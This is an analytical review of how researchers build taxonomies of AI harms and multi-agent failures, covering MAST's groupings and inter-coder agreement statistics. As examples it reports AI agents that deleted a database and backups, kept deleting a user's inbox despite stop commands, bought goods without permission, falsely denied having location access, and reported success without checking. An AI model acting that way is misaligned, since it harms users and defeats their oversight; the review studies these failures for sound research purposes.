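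The third pattern depends even more on the coder's outlook. The medical model treats disability as a deficiency in a person, while other models place much of the problem in surroundings that do not accommodate people. More careful reading would not settle whether an accurate system for detecting autism is harmful, because a coder who accepts the medical model could see no harm in it, while one who rejects that model may find harm in the system's purpose.

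Much of the change in standpoint came from the material, because Wang and colleagues chose venues that report disabled people's own experiences. The new patterns can't be credited simply to disabled coders. The first author did the annotation and synthesis, and the team describes itself as East Asian, South Asian and white scholars in computing, one of whom identified as non-binary and one as neurodivergent or disabled. A cleaner test would be to have a second team with a different background code the same 76 publications and see whether it finds the same three patterns.

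Wang and colleagues did not try to reach agreement on the labels. Like the reflexive researchers Braun and Clarke describe, they treated conflicting opinions as useful for understanding the harms. This makes sense for discovering patterns, but it leaves some categories unsettled. They place the inability to verify output under quality of service in the introduction but under interpersonal harms in the results. Interpersonal harms are their largest group, with 61 of the 175 instances, and its size depends partly on such placements.

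The focus on disability also led Wang and colleagues to merge two of the original categories, "increased labour" and "service or benefit loss", which they found too closely linked to separate. When a system cannot read a disabled person's face, voice or handwriting, the person either works harder to get the same result or gives up. A different standpoint can therefore lead coders to merge some categories as well as add others.

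### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of 1,331 child-related incidents, also started with categories from general taxonomies. The team kept most of the broad categories but changed the specific types of harm within them. During trial coding, it found cases that types designed for adults "could not hold without loss". These cases mainly involved sexualization, sexual exploitation, compulsive use and over-reliance. Sexualization and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, a third of the collection, and compulsive use accounts for another 79.

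One of the study's worked cases shows what coders would lose by using a general type. In 2023, pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into nude images, which then spread through group chats. The team coded the harm as sexualization, within a broad category for representation, dignity and social identity. It rejected "psychological" because the harm lies in how the images depict the girls to others. The girls had never used the app, so a coder who thinks of harm as something a system does to its user would have trouble classifying the harm to them, and a safety test that examines conversations between a child and a chatbot would miss it.

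The claim that existing types were inadequate is stronger for some additions than for others. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) had already listed addiction and over-reliance. It also listed "sexualisation", but defined it as "sexual interest in a technology or application", which doesn't describe what happened to the girls in Almendralejo. A coder using that list might file their case under objectification, loss of dignity or harassment, and all three would be defensible. But similar cases would then be scattered across types, and a count would not show that sexual depiction was the largest type of harm to children in the collection.

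Two members of the research team coded the incidents independently, then resolved their differences by discussion. Before any discussion, the team measured the two coders' agreement on 150 randomly chosen incidents using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. By Krippendorff's convention, scores above 0.80 support firm conclusions and scores between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones, so the team treats its findings about failure modes as provisional. The coders had most trouble separating violations of social norms from breaches of rules, and improper use from malicious use.

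The 0.73 figure is for the broad harm categories. The new child-specific types are one level below those, so it does not measure how consistently the coders distinguished sexualization from sexual exploitation, or compulsive use from over-reliance.

As in the disability review, the new types did not require coders from the affected group. The coders were adults working from adults' accounts, but they read only cases about children, so harms that might be a small part of a general database made up a large part of theirs. Looking at one group's cases separately is cheaper than recruiting new coders, and it may recover many of the missing categories, though not those for harms that adults never reported.

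### An open call for volunteers

AIAAIC, the incident project that Pownall founded, tried to widen the coding group. More than 25 volunteers answered an open call that began in June 2023. According to Abercrombie and colleagues, they came from several countries and included journalists and people with backgrounds in law, sociology and computer science. The group surveyed about 50 users of AIAAIC's database, reviewed earlier taxonomies and asked outside experts to comment on a draft. It met at least every two weeks and made decisions by "rough consensus", a practice from the body that sets internet standards, in which a group must consider every objection but can go ahead without satisfying everyone.

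The volunteers then tested the draft between February and April 2024, producing over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. A custom tool showed where their choices differed and calculated alpha for each incident. After each round, the group discussed the differences and revised the definitions, aiming to raise agreement. The resulting taxonomy has nine broad types of harm and 69 specific harms.

Abercrombie and colleagues describe the process well, but it is hard to tell what the wider group changed, because they do not trace particular categories to particular volunteers or compare the list with one that a small team might have written. They compare it with eight other taxonomies using AIAAIC's own nine broad types, so AIAAIC's was almost certain to cover all nine. None of the others does, though one covers eight. The testing rounds may also have worked against the aim of including more perspectives.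 When two volunteers disagree because they understand a harm differently, revising the definition to raise agreement may remove one of their meanings.

Involving more people can also produce overlapping categories. The specific harms in AIAAIC's taxonomy are deliberately not mutually exclusive, and annotators can choose as many as they like. For example, a teenager might talk to a companion chatbot for six hours a day and become anxious and withdrawn. This case fits "addiction", "alienation/isolation", "over-reliance" (whose definition mentions addiction and anxiety as results) and "anxiety/depression" (whose definition gives addiction as a cause). One annotator might record one of these harms and another all four, even if they agree about what happened.

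This overlap helps a journalist searching a database, because any of the four labels will lead to the case. But it makes it harder to say which harm is most common, since the totals depend on how many labels each annotator tends to use. The child-incident study avoided this problem by allowing only one individual harm and one societal harm per incident. As a result, when a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, the individual harm was coded as "loss of life", and any earlier psychological harm was left out of the harm counts.

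Categories seem more likely to overlap when many people contribute, because including two similar proposals is easier than persuading a volunteer to give one up. But Wang and colleagues had one main annotator and still placed one pattern in two groups.

### Asking people what "erasure" means

Researchers can also keep their own taxonomy and ask other people to test it. *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to erasure, which is speech that disempowers social groups by denying or ignoring meaningful differences. A taxonomy by Corvi and colleagues divides erasure into 12 patterns, such as denying that a group exists, treating two groups as the same, and playing down a group's suffering.

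Nguyen and colleagues held six two-hour workshops in New York with 23 participants. Participants first described similar harms from their own lives, before anyone had used the word "erasure". They then wrote definitions and examples, and sorted 40 statements into erasure, other harmful speech and harmless speech. They saw the taxonomy only after these activities, since seeing it earlier might have limited what they thought of.

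Participants' own definitions largely matched the taxonomy, but they drew some boundaries differently. Many labelled "No straight people are allowed here" as harmful but not as erasure, because straight people are not a marginalised group. They accepted a women-only event, but counted it as erasure when the announcement told trans women to make their own spaces, since this implied that trans women are not women. The taxonomy lists exclusion as a form of erasure without specifying which groups this covers.

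They also described forms of erasure that the taxonomy did not cover. One was failing to credit a group for what it created, as when a company sells mahjong to white customers as its own invention. Nguyen and colleagues propose adding this as a new pattern. Another form appears only across many outputs. A single love story about a man and a woman is not necessarily erasure, but one participant said it would be if the system was still writing the same kind of story after 100 prompts. A coder who labels outputs one at a time could not detect this pattern, whatever their background, so accepting the participant's view would mean changing what coders read as well as adding a label.

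The workshops also show why participants should not write the list alone. They produced no examples for six of the 12 patterns, including threats to exclude a group and refusals to accommodate one. When participants saw these patterns in the taxonomy, they agreed that the patterns were erasure. Their agreement is weak evidence, because Nguyen and colleagues observed that people who are shown a taxonomy tend to say it looks reasonable. But a list based only on the participants' examples would have omitted half of the patterns, some of which are easy to recognise once pointed out.

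Nguyen and colleagues kept control over what would count as a gap. Some participants said that labels such as "anti-vaxxer" and "MAGA" erase people, because others stop listening to anyone given one. The researchers recorded this as an open question about the concept's boundary, noting that the labels refer to political positions and not to marginalised groups. They did not recommend a new pattern for these labels, although they had recommended one for uncredited cultural contributions. The distinction follows from the original definition, but a different team could have changed that definition. One co-author had also worked on the original taxonomy and helped to judge whether apparent gaps were real or misunderstandings, but did not code the transcripts. Nguyen and colleagues disclose this and say that they did not give participants full authority over the concept. They have not yet built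 a measurement from the revised version, so it is unknown whether the changes would improve one.

### Whom the participants represent

Nguyen and colleagues' participants did not represent the full range of people whom erasure might affect. They had to be adults with experience of online media or AI. Of the 23, 17 were aged 25 to 34, 14 used AI every day, about half used it professionally, and three were Black. Nguyen and colleagues also note that the group leaned liberal, which matters because erasure is a politically contested concept. A more conservative group might have pushed harder for the pattern about dismissive labels and rejected some of the existing patterns.

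A more balanced sample would help only partly, because with 23 people and dozens of relevant groups, each group would get one or two members at best, and none would have a mandate to speak for the others. AIAAIC's open call has a different bias, since it favours people who can attend unpaid meetings every two weeks. In the disability review, blind and visually impaired people appear in 23 of the 76 publications, more than any other group, probably because many of the studies concern computer vision. Wang and colleagues also suspect that searching for the word "disability" missed work on Deaf people. They warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the language of participation to disguise a process that mainly extracts something from the people involved.

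These problems are a reason to be careful about what a wider group can prove. A single participant is enough to show that a harm exists and that no category on a list covers it, just as one trace can show that a failure happens. Researchers need a much better sample to show that a community considers the harm common or important, or would accept the name they chose for it.

Teams can at least record where each concern came from. For every harm in their review, Wang and colleagues noted whether it came from a disabled participant or author, a contributor who was not disabled, or someone whose status was unknown. They also noted whether it arose from a real system, a research prototype or a hypothetical scenario. Readers can then check whether a category about blind people is based on what blind people reported or on what sighted researchers expected them to experience.

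## Merging, splitting and grouping the codes

After reading a few hundred cases, coders usually have too many labels to be useful. During consolidation, the team merges some labels, splits others, decides how detailed the list should be and groups the labels under headings. These decisions can change which problem looks most common, even if nobody rereads the cases.

### Rules for merging and splitting

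Few teams state their rules as fully as Li and colleagues, who built the taxonomy of 65 failure types from research papers and GitHub. They merged two labels if both referred to the same mechanism. They split a label if the failures under it looked alike but had different causes, showed up through different signals or needed different remedies. They kept a category only if it had diagnostic or engineering value that the existing categories lacked. When GitHub records did not fit the list, they added a new type only if several such records showed the same mechanism. After every change they went back over the earlier records so that the whole dataset followed the same version of the list.

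Li and colleagues' main example is a failed tool call, which may look much the same to the user in three cases that they code differently. If the agent invented a wrong argument, the failure counts as "tool misuse", and the developer needs to work on the agent. If the outside service failed, it counts as an "external API or tool failure", and the developer should look at that service instead. If the agent keeps retrying the same call without using the error message, it needs a retry limit, so they treat that as a failure of self-regulation.

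These rules would change the analysis of the clinic's trace, in which "treating a weak match as proof" and "reporting success without looking" were both grouped under "acting on an untested assumption". Li and colleagues would probably keep the two codes apart, because the agent needs a second identifier, such as a date of birth, to prevent the first, while somebody has to open a few records after the merge to prevent the second.

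Li and colleagues checked whether the distinction between agent and outside service matches where programmers make fixes. They inspected 50 GitHub failures and found a visible fix for 17. Programmers fixed all ten failures labelled external by changing something outside the agent, and four of the seven labelled as agent failures by changing the agent itself. This fits the distinction, but the coders could often read about the fix when they chose the label, so some of the match comes from the fix influencing the label.

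The right remedy also depends on who is supposed to apply it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database into 12 failure modes, and they split a mode when its incidents differed in what the user could have done. One coding agent deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds, which left the user no chance to act, so the incident counts as "no timely intervention". Another began mass-deleting a Gmail inbox and ignored the user's repeated commands to stop, which counts as "intervention or handoff failure". An engineer might file both under destructive operations and make the agent ask before deleting anything.

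The same team merged modes when their incidents turned out to be the same breakdown seen from different positions. For example, "boundary violation", where an agent does more than the user understood they had delegated, came to include cases in which users could not tell what an agent had access to. As a result, Snapchat's chatbot, which told a user it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's, shares a mode with an OpenAI agent that bought eggs when a journalist had asked it to find cheap ones. Li and colleagues' rules would probably separate the two, since the chatbot needs to describe its access truthfully and the shopping agent needs to ask before it pays. Either choice can be defended, but the total of 261 boundary violations does not show how often agents spend money without permission.

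Other papers give no rule for combining codes. Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, classified 3,864 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and report that three of them developed the initial categories "through thorough discussion and iterative refinement". Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, give examples of what they merged, such as grouping faults in model configuration and token handling under "LLM integration problems", but do not say what made two labels similar enough to merge.

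Without a written rule or a record of the merges, a reader cannot work out why a label disappeared, and a second team cannot try the same procedure on the same labels. Even Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who explain their reasons, give only one example of a split and one of a merge from more than sixteen rounds of revision. Discussion can still produce good categories, and a written rule leaves a lot to judgement, because people can disagree about what counts as the same mechanism.

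### How detailed the list should be

Broad categories tend to rank first because they take in more cases. In Zhang and colleagues' list of five bug types, functional bugs account for 67%, followed by usability and interface bugs with 17.9%. A functional bug is any defect that stops a core feature from working as intended, from a file edit that never happens to a search that returns the wrong files. If the team had divided functional bugs into four types of equal size, each would have had just under 17%, and usability and interface bugs would have been the most common type. The team also sorted the bugs by root cause into ten categories, the largest of which holds 21.4%. The paper's abstract combines the top two and reports that 37.3% of bugs come from API, integration or configuration errors.

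The number of categories is a poor guide to how detailed a taxonomy is. Li and colleagues matched their 65 types to the 14 failure modes in MAST, a taxonomy for multi-agent systems. About 63% of their GitHub records and 67% of their records from papers belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. But MAST draws finer distinctions about how agents coordinate, because its makers studied coordination specifically.

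The matching is uncertain. Li and colleagues also checked 50 individual failures against MAST and judged that it could not express 39 of them. The match between types had implied 33, and the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 failures. Someone who compares two taxonomies by their category names could easily be wrong about what they share.

Finer categories also have drawbacks, since each contains fewer cases and coders have more chances to confuse one category with another. Some teams publish several levels of categories so that readers can choose between them. Shah and colleagues, for example, group 34 fault types into 14 categories and four broad dimensions. This works well for looking up a fault, but a claim such as "the most common problem is X" still depends on the level the writer picked.

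### One label per case, or several

Several things went wrong in the clinic's trace, from the match by name alone to the report of success. A team that allows only one label per case has to decide which of these problems the label should describe.

In an early version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, the paper that introduced MAST, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that not every failure is the checking agent's fault, even though a perfect checker would catch them all, because poor specifications, design and communication also contribute. But how many failures are coded under verification depends heavily on which fault a coder labels. Even if two coders read the same traces and applied their rules perfectly, one who always labels the last missed chance to stop a failure would put nearly everything under verification, while one who always labels the earliest fault would put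 almost nothing there.

Li and colleagues reduce the problem by dividing each bug report into separate faults before labelling them. They then assign each fault one main workflow stage and one main agent capability. They use the stage where the defect entered if the evidence shows it, and otherwise the stage where it first becomes visible. If an agent gives a wrong answer because it misunderstood the goal, they count the fault under goal interpretation, even though the user sees only the wrong answer. The rule favours early causes, and Li and colleagues say they have not estimated how many failures span several stages.

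MAST allows several modes per trace, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues allow several per incident. This keeps more information but makes failure counts sensitive to splitting. Suppose a checking agent compares totals without opening any records in ten of 100 traces (invented figures). A team with one mode for poor checking counts ten failures. If it splits that mode into "compares totals only" and "opens no records", it counts 20, so the verification group doubles in size even though the agents behaved the same way.

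### Cases that fit nowhere

A single "other" category mixes cases that no category fits with cases that coders don't know enough about to label. Li and colleagues use general codes when they know whether the agent or something outside it was responsible but don't have the evidence to assign a more specific type. The general code for outside causes holds 6.4% of the GitHub records, making it the third-largest type there, but only 0.5% of the records from papers. Bug reports often stop before anyone finds the cause, so the size of this code probably depends more on how well people documented the failures than on what the failures were.

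Their "mixed" label is similarly ambiguous. It covers cases where the agent and an outside condition both contributed, and also cases where the evidence does not favour either. Readers therefore cannot tell from the count how often agents and services fail together.

MAST has no "other" category for failures outside its 14 modes. A coder who notices one while the list is still open can raise it with the team, but a developer who later applies the finished list to new traces gets results for only the 14 modes, with no sign that anything was missed. Adding an "other" option with a short written description would take little effort, and the descriptions could show when the list needs a new category.

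### Choosing the headings

The headings that group categories often come from outside the data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues took theirs from guidelines that Amershi and colleagues wrote for an earlier generation of AI systems. The guidelines follow a user's involvement in stages, from the start, through the interaction and its errors, to the longer term. Wang, Zhu and colleagues merged the first stage into the second because questions about what an agent is and can do stay open while it works. They also assigned each description to a stage before looking for failure modes within that stage, so similar labels from different stages were less likely to be compared and merged.

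Shah and colleagues group faults by the part of the system in which they occur. They avoid some hard choices by also sorting the same faults three times, by type, symptom and root cause. Of the 28 faults that showed up as dependency installation errors, 26 were caused by changes in outside software that the agent relied on, so sorting those faults by symptom or by cause would give almost the same groups. But among the 24 cases of odd agent behaviour, such as repeated steps or lost context, the most common root cause accounted for only 12, and putting all 24 under one heading would suggest that they needed the same remedy.

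### How Cemri and colleagues made MAST

Cemri and colleagues began with about 150 traces from five systems, with at least 30 from each. The agents in HyperAgent repaired real software, those in AppWorld operated simulated apps such as email and a music player, and those in AG2 solved maths problems. ChatDev and MetaGPT, which imitate software companies with roles such as chief executive and programmer, wrote small programs. The team chose tasks each system was meant to handle and avoided artificially difficult ones.

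Six annotators with experience of such systems each spent more than 20 hours on the traces. They followed the coding steps of grounded theory until they judged that they had reached saturation. They grouped the open codes into failure modes and the modes into larger groups. Three annotators then tested the draft on small sets of traces, and merged, split, added and deleted modes until they could apply the list consistently. The final list had 14 modes in three groups. A language model later applied it to 1,642 traces from seven systems, which produced the shares below.

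| Group | Failure modes and their shares | Total |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Step repetition 15.7%; not recognizing task completion 12.4%; disobeying the task specification 11.8%; losing the conversation history 2.8%; disobeying the role specification 1.5% | 44.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Mismatch between reasoning and action 13.2%; task derailment 7.4%; failing to ask for clarification 6.8%; conversation reset 2.2%; ignoring another agent's input 1.9%; withholding information 0.85% | 32.35% |
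| Task verification | Incorrect verification 9.1%; no or incomplete verification 8.2%; premature termination 6.2% | 23.5% |

The shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so they are shares of all the failures recorded and not of traces.

The name of the first group changed between versions of the paper, from "specification and system design" to "specification issues" to "system design issues". A developer who reads only the totals, and sees that 44% of failures are "specification issues", might start by writing clearer instructions, but might consider rebuilding the system if the same failures were called "system design issues".

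### Moving one mode to another group

Two of the modes concern when the agents stop working. Cemri and colleagues put "premature termination", in which agents stop too early, under verification. They put "not recognizing task completion", in which agents carry on after they should have stopped, under system design. The first version of the paper called the verification group "task verification and termination", a name that would fit both modes.

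The second and third rows below show what the totals would be if the two modes shared a group. These totals are new calculations from the shares that Cemri and colleagues published.

| Grouping | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 44.2% | 32.35% | 23.5% |
| "Not recognizing task completion" moved to verification | 31.8% | 32.35% | 35.9% |
| "Premature termination" moved to system design | 50.4% | 32.35% | 17.3% |

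Moving "not recognizing task completion" to another group swaps the ranks of the largest and smallest groups without changing any trace's labels. Moving "premature termination" instead puts just over half of all failures under system design.

One of the paper's examples gives good reason for the published grouping. An AG2 agent correctly reports that a maths problem about ribbon cannot be solved because it leaves out a necessary number. The other agent replies with a standard message telling it to continue, and sends it again each time the first agent repeats that it needs more information. The designer needed to give the agents a way to end the conversation. More careful checking would not have helped, since the first agent was already right.

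Some of the paper's counts are consistent with this. When Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT with the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder, they recorded this failure 94 times in ChatDev and three times in MetaGPT. Because the model was the same, a difference this large suggests that system design strongly affects how often the failure occurs. In another comparison, which had very few cases, the failure appeared only in runs that did not complete their task, while verification failures were also common in successful runs.

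The case for moving the mode is that an agent must judge whether the task is done before it can stop at the right time. Stopping too early and stopping too late are opposite mistakes in that judgement. A single remedy can also address both groups. In one experiment, Cemri and colleagues changed ChatDev so that work ended only when the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review. This changed both the stopping rule and the verification.

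The right grouping depends on what the groups are for, so it cannot be determined from the traces. A developer deciding what to fix first would do better to look at the shares of the 14 modes, which are the same under every grouping. Step repetition has the largest share, but group totals would not show this.

### Whether system design matters most

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that system design is the main problem and that better models alone will not remove the failures in MAST. They compare agents to people in an organisation, where even capable people can fail badly if the structure is poor. Their conjecture is plausible, but the 44.2% figure supports it only weakly, partly because of the regrouping above and partly because of what the team chose to study.

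They chose to focus on failures that better system design could reduce. In an early version of the paper, they report seeing common language model failures, such as repeated text, and leaving them out because these also happen when a model works alone. That choice makes sense for a guide to building multi-agent systems. But the published shares would be the same even if the annotators had left out 500 failures that only a better model could fix. The shares can therefore help to compare design problems with each other, but not with model problems.

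Zhang and colleagues made a similar choice in their study of coding tools. They did not normally count a model's inherent inaccuracies as bugs, except when the tool went wrong consistently, and they add that users rarely report such inaccuracies. They conclude that bugs come mainly from engineering problems rather than errors in the model's reasoning. "AI logic and behaviour" accounts for 10% of their bugs, but this figure leaves out some model errors because of how they defined a bug.

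A group's heading can also suggest a cause that the failure modes in it do not establish. "Disobeying the task specification" counts as a system design issue, although an agent may disobey clear instructions because its model follows instructions badly. "Mismatch between reasoning and action" counts as misalignment between agents, although a single agent can reason one way and act another. Moving these two modes, along with step repetition and disobeying the role specification, into a new group for the behaviour of individual agents would give that group 42.2% of failures and leave system design with 15.2%, based on the published shares. This grouping is as debatable as the original, and it supports nearly the opposite conclusion.

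Cemri and colleagues' experiments are better evidence because they changed the design and kept the model fixed. ChatDev originally solved eight of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). It solved 11 (34.4%) with improved prompts and 13 (40.6%) with the new stopping rule. Even if the redesigned system solved the original eight tasks and five more, all five changes would go in the same direction by luck one time in 16. On HumanEval, an easier set of programming problems, success rose only from 89.6% to 91.5%.

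The AG2 experiments used 200 maths problems and six repetitions. The redesign split the work between a problem solver, a coder and a verifier.

| AG2 configuration | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Improved prompt | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Redesigned team of agents | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The improved prompt added about five points with either model, while replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4o in the original system added nothing, which supports the conjecture. But the redesigned team clearly helped only with GPT-4o. Its small gain with GPT-4 was not statistically significant, so the benefit of a design can depend on the model. The improved prompt also told the agents to verify their answers, so we can't tell from its success whether a developer should start with MAST's first group or its third.

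Cemri and colleagues regard the gains as too small and conclude that multi-agent systems need deeper structural changes. ChatDev still failed 19 of the 32 tasks after the redesign. A deeper redesign might fix some of these failures, but they could also be due to the limits of the model. Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment that varies both the model and the design on the same tasks.

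The paper makes one such comparison, though for another purpose. Cemri and colleagues ran two openly available models in both ChatDev and MetaGPT and counted the failure modes in 400 traces. The totals below are sums of their counts.

| Model | ChatDev: all failures (system design) | MetaGPT: all failures (system design) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 293 (230) | 213 (51) |
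| CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters | 801 (361) | 580 (304) |

Changing the model multiplied the number of recorded failures by about 2.7 in either system, while changing the system altered it by a factor of about 1.4 with either model. In MetaGPT, failures in the "system design" group rose from 51 to 304 when only the model changed. The design still made a large difference to particular failures. With the stronger model, one system had 94 cases of not recognizing completion and the other had three, but with the weaker model those counts became 97 and 76.

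This comparison does not prove that models matter more than system design, because it sets a large change of model against a modest change of system. CodeLlama is much smaller and older than Qwen2.5-Coder, while ChatDev and MetaGPT are fairly similar designs. Two models of similar strength and two very different designs could give the opposite result. Cemri and colleagues compare GPT-4o with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatDev with MetaGPT, and say that both the model and the system design strongly affect which failures occur. Their experiments support the claim that design matters, but whether it matters most depends on the models and designs compared. Every model in these experiments dates from early 2025 or before.

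## Agreement between coders as a test and as a pressure

Three annotators settled the final list of modes in MAST partly by labelling the same traces separately and comparing the results. Many teams test a draft taxonomy this way. If one person finds "checking the wrong thing" in the clinic's trace and another finds nothing, either the definition is unclear or someone has made a mistake. The comparison also produces an agreement score that the team will want to raise, and changing the list is often the easiest way to raise it.

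### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two coders make the same decision. It can mislead when most decisions are "no". Two coders who each flagged 4% of traces at random would still agree on about 92% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often we would expect the two coders to agree if they had used each label as often as they did, but assigned the labels without looking at the traces. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. By a common convention, values above 0.4 are called "moderate" and values above 0.6 "substantial".

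In this invented example, two coders read the same 100 traces and decide whether each contains a rare failure and, separately, whether it contains a common one.

| | Rare failure | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Traces each coder flags | 4 | 40 |
| Traces both flag | 1 | 34 |
| Traces only one flags | 6 | 12 |
| Traces neither flags | 93 | 54 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 88% |
| Chance agreement | 92.3% | 52% |
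| κ | 0.22 | 0.75 |

For the rare failure, the probability that both coders say "yes" by chance is 0.04 × 0.04, and the probability that both say "no" is 0.96 × 0.96, so the expected chance agreement is 0.923. The coders' agreement could therefore exceed chance by at most 7.7 percentage points, and it did so by 1.7. For the common failure, the maximum was 48 points and the coders reached 36.

The low score for the rare failure reflects a real problem. The coders agreed on only one of the seven traces that at least one of them flagged. Raw agreement obscures this because it also counts the 93 traces that neither coder flagged.

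Cohen's κ compares two coders. A team of three or more can average κ over all the pairs or use Fleiss' kappa, which gives a single figure for the whole group. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) does both for five annotators. It also weights the pairwise version so that a disagreement between 0 and 0.5 counts less than one between 0 and 1. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure in the child-incident study, compares observed disagreement with the amount expected by chance. It works with any number of coders, missing labels, and ordered or numerical scales, so it suits a large team whose members each read only some of the cases.

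### Why rare categories tend to score lower

κ can fall as a failure becomes rarer even if the coders are equally good at spotting it. Suppose each coder notices the failure in 90% of the traces that contain it and wrongly reports it in 3% of the others, and that their mistakes are independent (invented figures).

| Share of traces with the failure | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 89% | 0.77 |
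| 4% | 94% | 0.48 |
| 1% | 94% | 0.20 |

If a failure occurs in 1% of 1,000 traces, a coder would correctly flag nine of the ten cases and wrongly flag about 30 other traces. Most of the flags would be false alarms, and two coders seldom raise the same false alarm by chance.

The same effect appears in published studies. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), two reviewers accepted or rejected 180 failure-mode labels and agreed on 97.2% of them, but κ was 0.53. They accepted nearly every label, so chance agreement was high and the score depended on about five disagreements. In *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026), two annotators agreed on 90% of 60 possible failures, but κ was higher, at 0.74, because their decisions were more evenly divided between yes and no.

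Rare categories don't always have a low κ. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports agreement on several patterns under three labelling conditions. For a pattern called "the drift", raw agreement was 93% or 94% and κ was between 0.28 and 0.32. For "the death spiral", raw agreement was 98% or 99% and κ was between 0.68 and 0.80. The figures from the first condition imply that labellers used "the drift" in about 5% of cases and "the death spiral" in fewer than 4%, so the rarer label had the higher κ. A low κ for a rare category can therefore mean that its boundary is unclear, that a few false alarms outnumbered the few real cases, or both.

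Some researchers report other statistics alongside κ because of this problem. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses PABAK, which is twice the raw agreement minus one. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as κ but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of cases that the coders flag. In the invented example, AC1 is 0.94 for the rare failure and 0.77 for the common one, which reverses their order under κ. This ranking is odd, because both coders flagged only one of the seven cases in which at least one of them saw the rare failure.

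Whether a team seems to have improved can also depend on which statistic it uses. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two annotators judged whether customer-service agents had followed company policy in 120 conversations. Agreement was low, so they met to clarify the criteria and then labelled all 120 again.

| Measure | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 65.0% | 74.2% |
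| κ | 0.317 | 0.306 |
| AC1 | 0.315 | 0.595 |

The meeting nearly doubled agreement as measured by AC1 but did not improve it as measured by κ. After the meeting, both annotators answered "yes" at least 69% of the time, which raised the chance agreement that κ subtracts. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one will get a false impression. It would help if teams published the four counts behind each score: how many cases both coders flagged, how many each flagged alone, and how many neither flagged.

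### How a target changes the list

Suppose a team using the two invented categories above reports an average κ of 0.48, the mean of 0.22 and 0.75. If the team drops the rare category, the average rises to 0.75, even though the coders haven't read the traces any more carefully.

Merging the rare failure with a common one can raise agreement further, but readers can then no longer tell that the rare failure exists. Suppose that whenever only one coder flagged the rare failure, the other had flagged the common one in the same trace. Under the merged label, those six traces become agreements. The coders now agree on 94 of 100 traces, chance agreement is about 51%, and κ is 0.88.

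A team can also raise κ without changing the list of categories. If it pools all 200 decisions about the two categories before calculating κ, it gets 0.74 instead of 0.48. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System* notes this effect in its own results. The pooled figure gives the coders credit for knowing that some categories are more common than others.

*Coherence Collapse* (2026) shows how much grouping can affect agreement on real labels. A second author sorted 100 failures of coding agents into six categories without seeing the labels that a fixed rule had assigned. Agreement between the author and the rule was κ = 0.68. It rose to 0.71 when the same labels were grouped more broadly, and to 0.80 with the broadest grouping. The paper reports all three figures, so readers can use the one that fits the level of detail in each claim. A team that published only the 0.80 could call its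 labelling highly reliable without disclosing that agreement was lower on finer distinctions.

Merging is sometimes right, because if careful coders cannot use the trace to distinguish two failures, people who apply the finished list probably can't either, and separate counts would mean little. But κ does not account for how serious a failure is. An extreme case is the reintroduced security weakness that Bai and colleagues found in a single project. With one example among 100 traces, κ is 1 if both coders flag it and 0 if one misses it. A team that requires every category to reach 0.6 would keep or delete this category because of a single coding decision.

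Im limited the pressure by deciding beforehand to hold one meeting and relabel once, with no further rounds to reach an agreement target, and by releasing the original labels. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead kept a doubtful category, a group of failures in the reasoning of AI research agents, and warned readers that it is lower-confidence because such failures are harder to judge than a mismatch between a report and its code.

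### MAST's three rounds

Cemri and colleagues tested their draft taxonomy in three rounds. In each, three annotators separately labelled five traces and then discussed every disagreement. In the first round, agreement (κ) was 0.24, according to the first version of the paper. The team then redefined, split, merged, added and removed failure modes. Agreement was 0.92 in the second round and 0.84 in the third, and the paper's abstract reports the mean of these two, 0.88.

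Leaving out the first round is reasonable, because 0.24 measures agreement on a draft that the team later changed. The annotators also used fresh traces in each round, so they couldn't agree just by remembering what the group had decided about a particular trace, and the team wasn't testing its definitions on the cases it had used to revise them. But all the traces came from the collection of about 150 that the team had read to build the taxonomy.

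The use of the same annotators throughout is harder to dismiss. They spent about ten hours resolving disagreements and rewriting the definitions together, and they probably settled many borderline cases in ways that never reached the written definitions, which are all a newcomer would have. For example, they may have learned how many repeated steps the others would tolerate before calling it "step repetition". The 0.88 therefore probably overstates the agreement newcomers would reach, though they would probably do better than the first round's 0.24 because the final definitions should be clearer.

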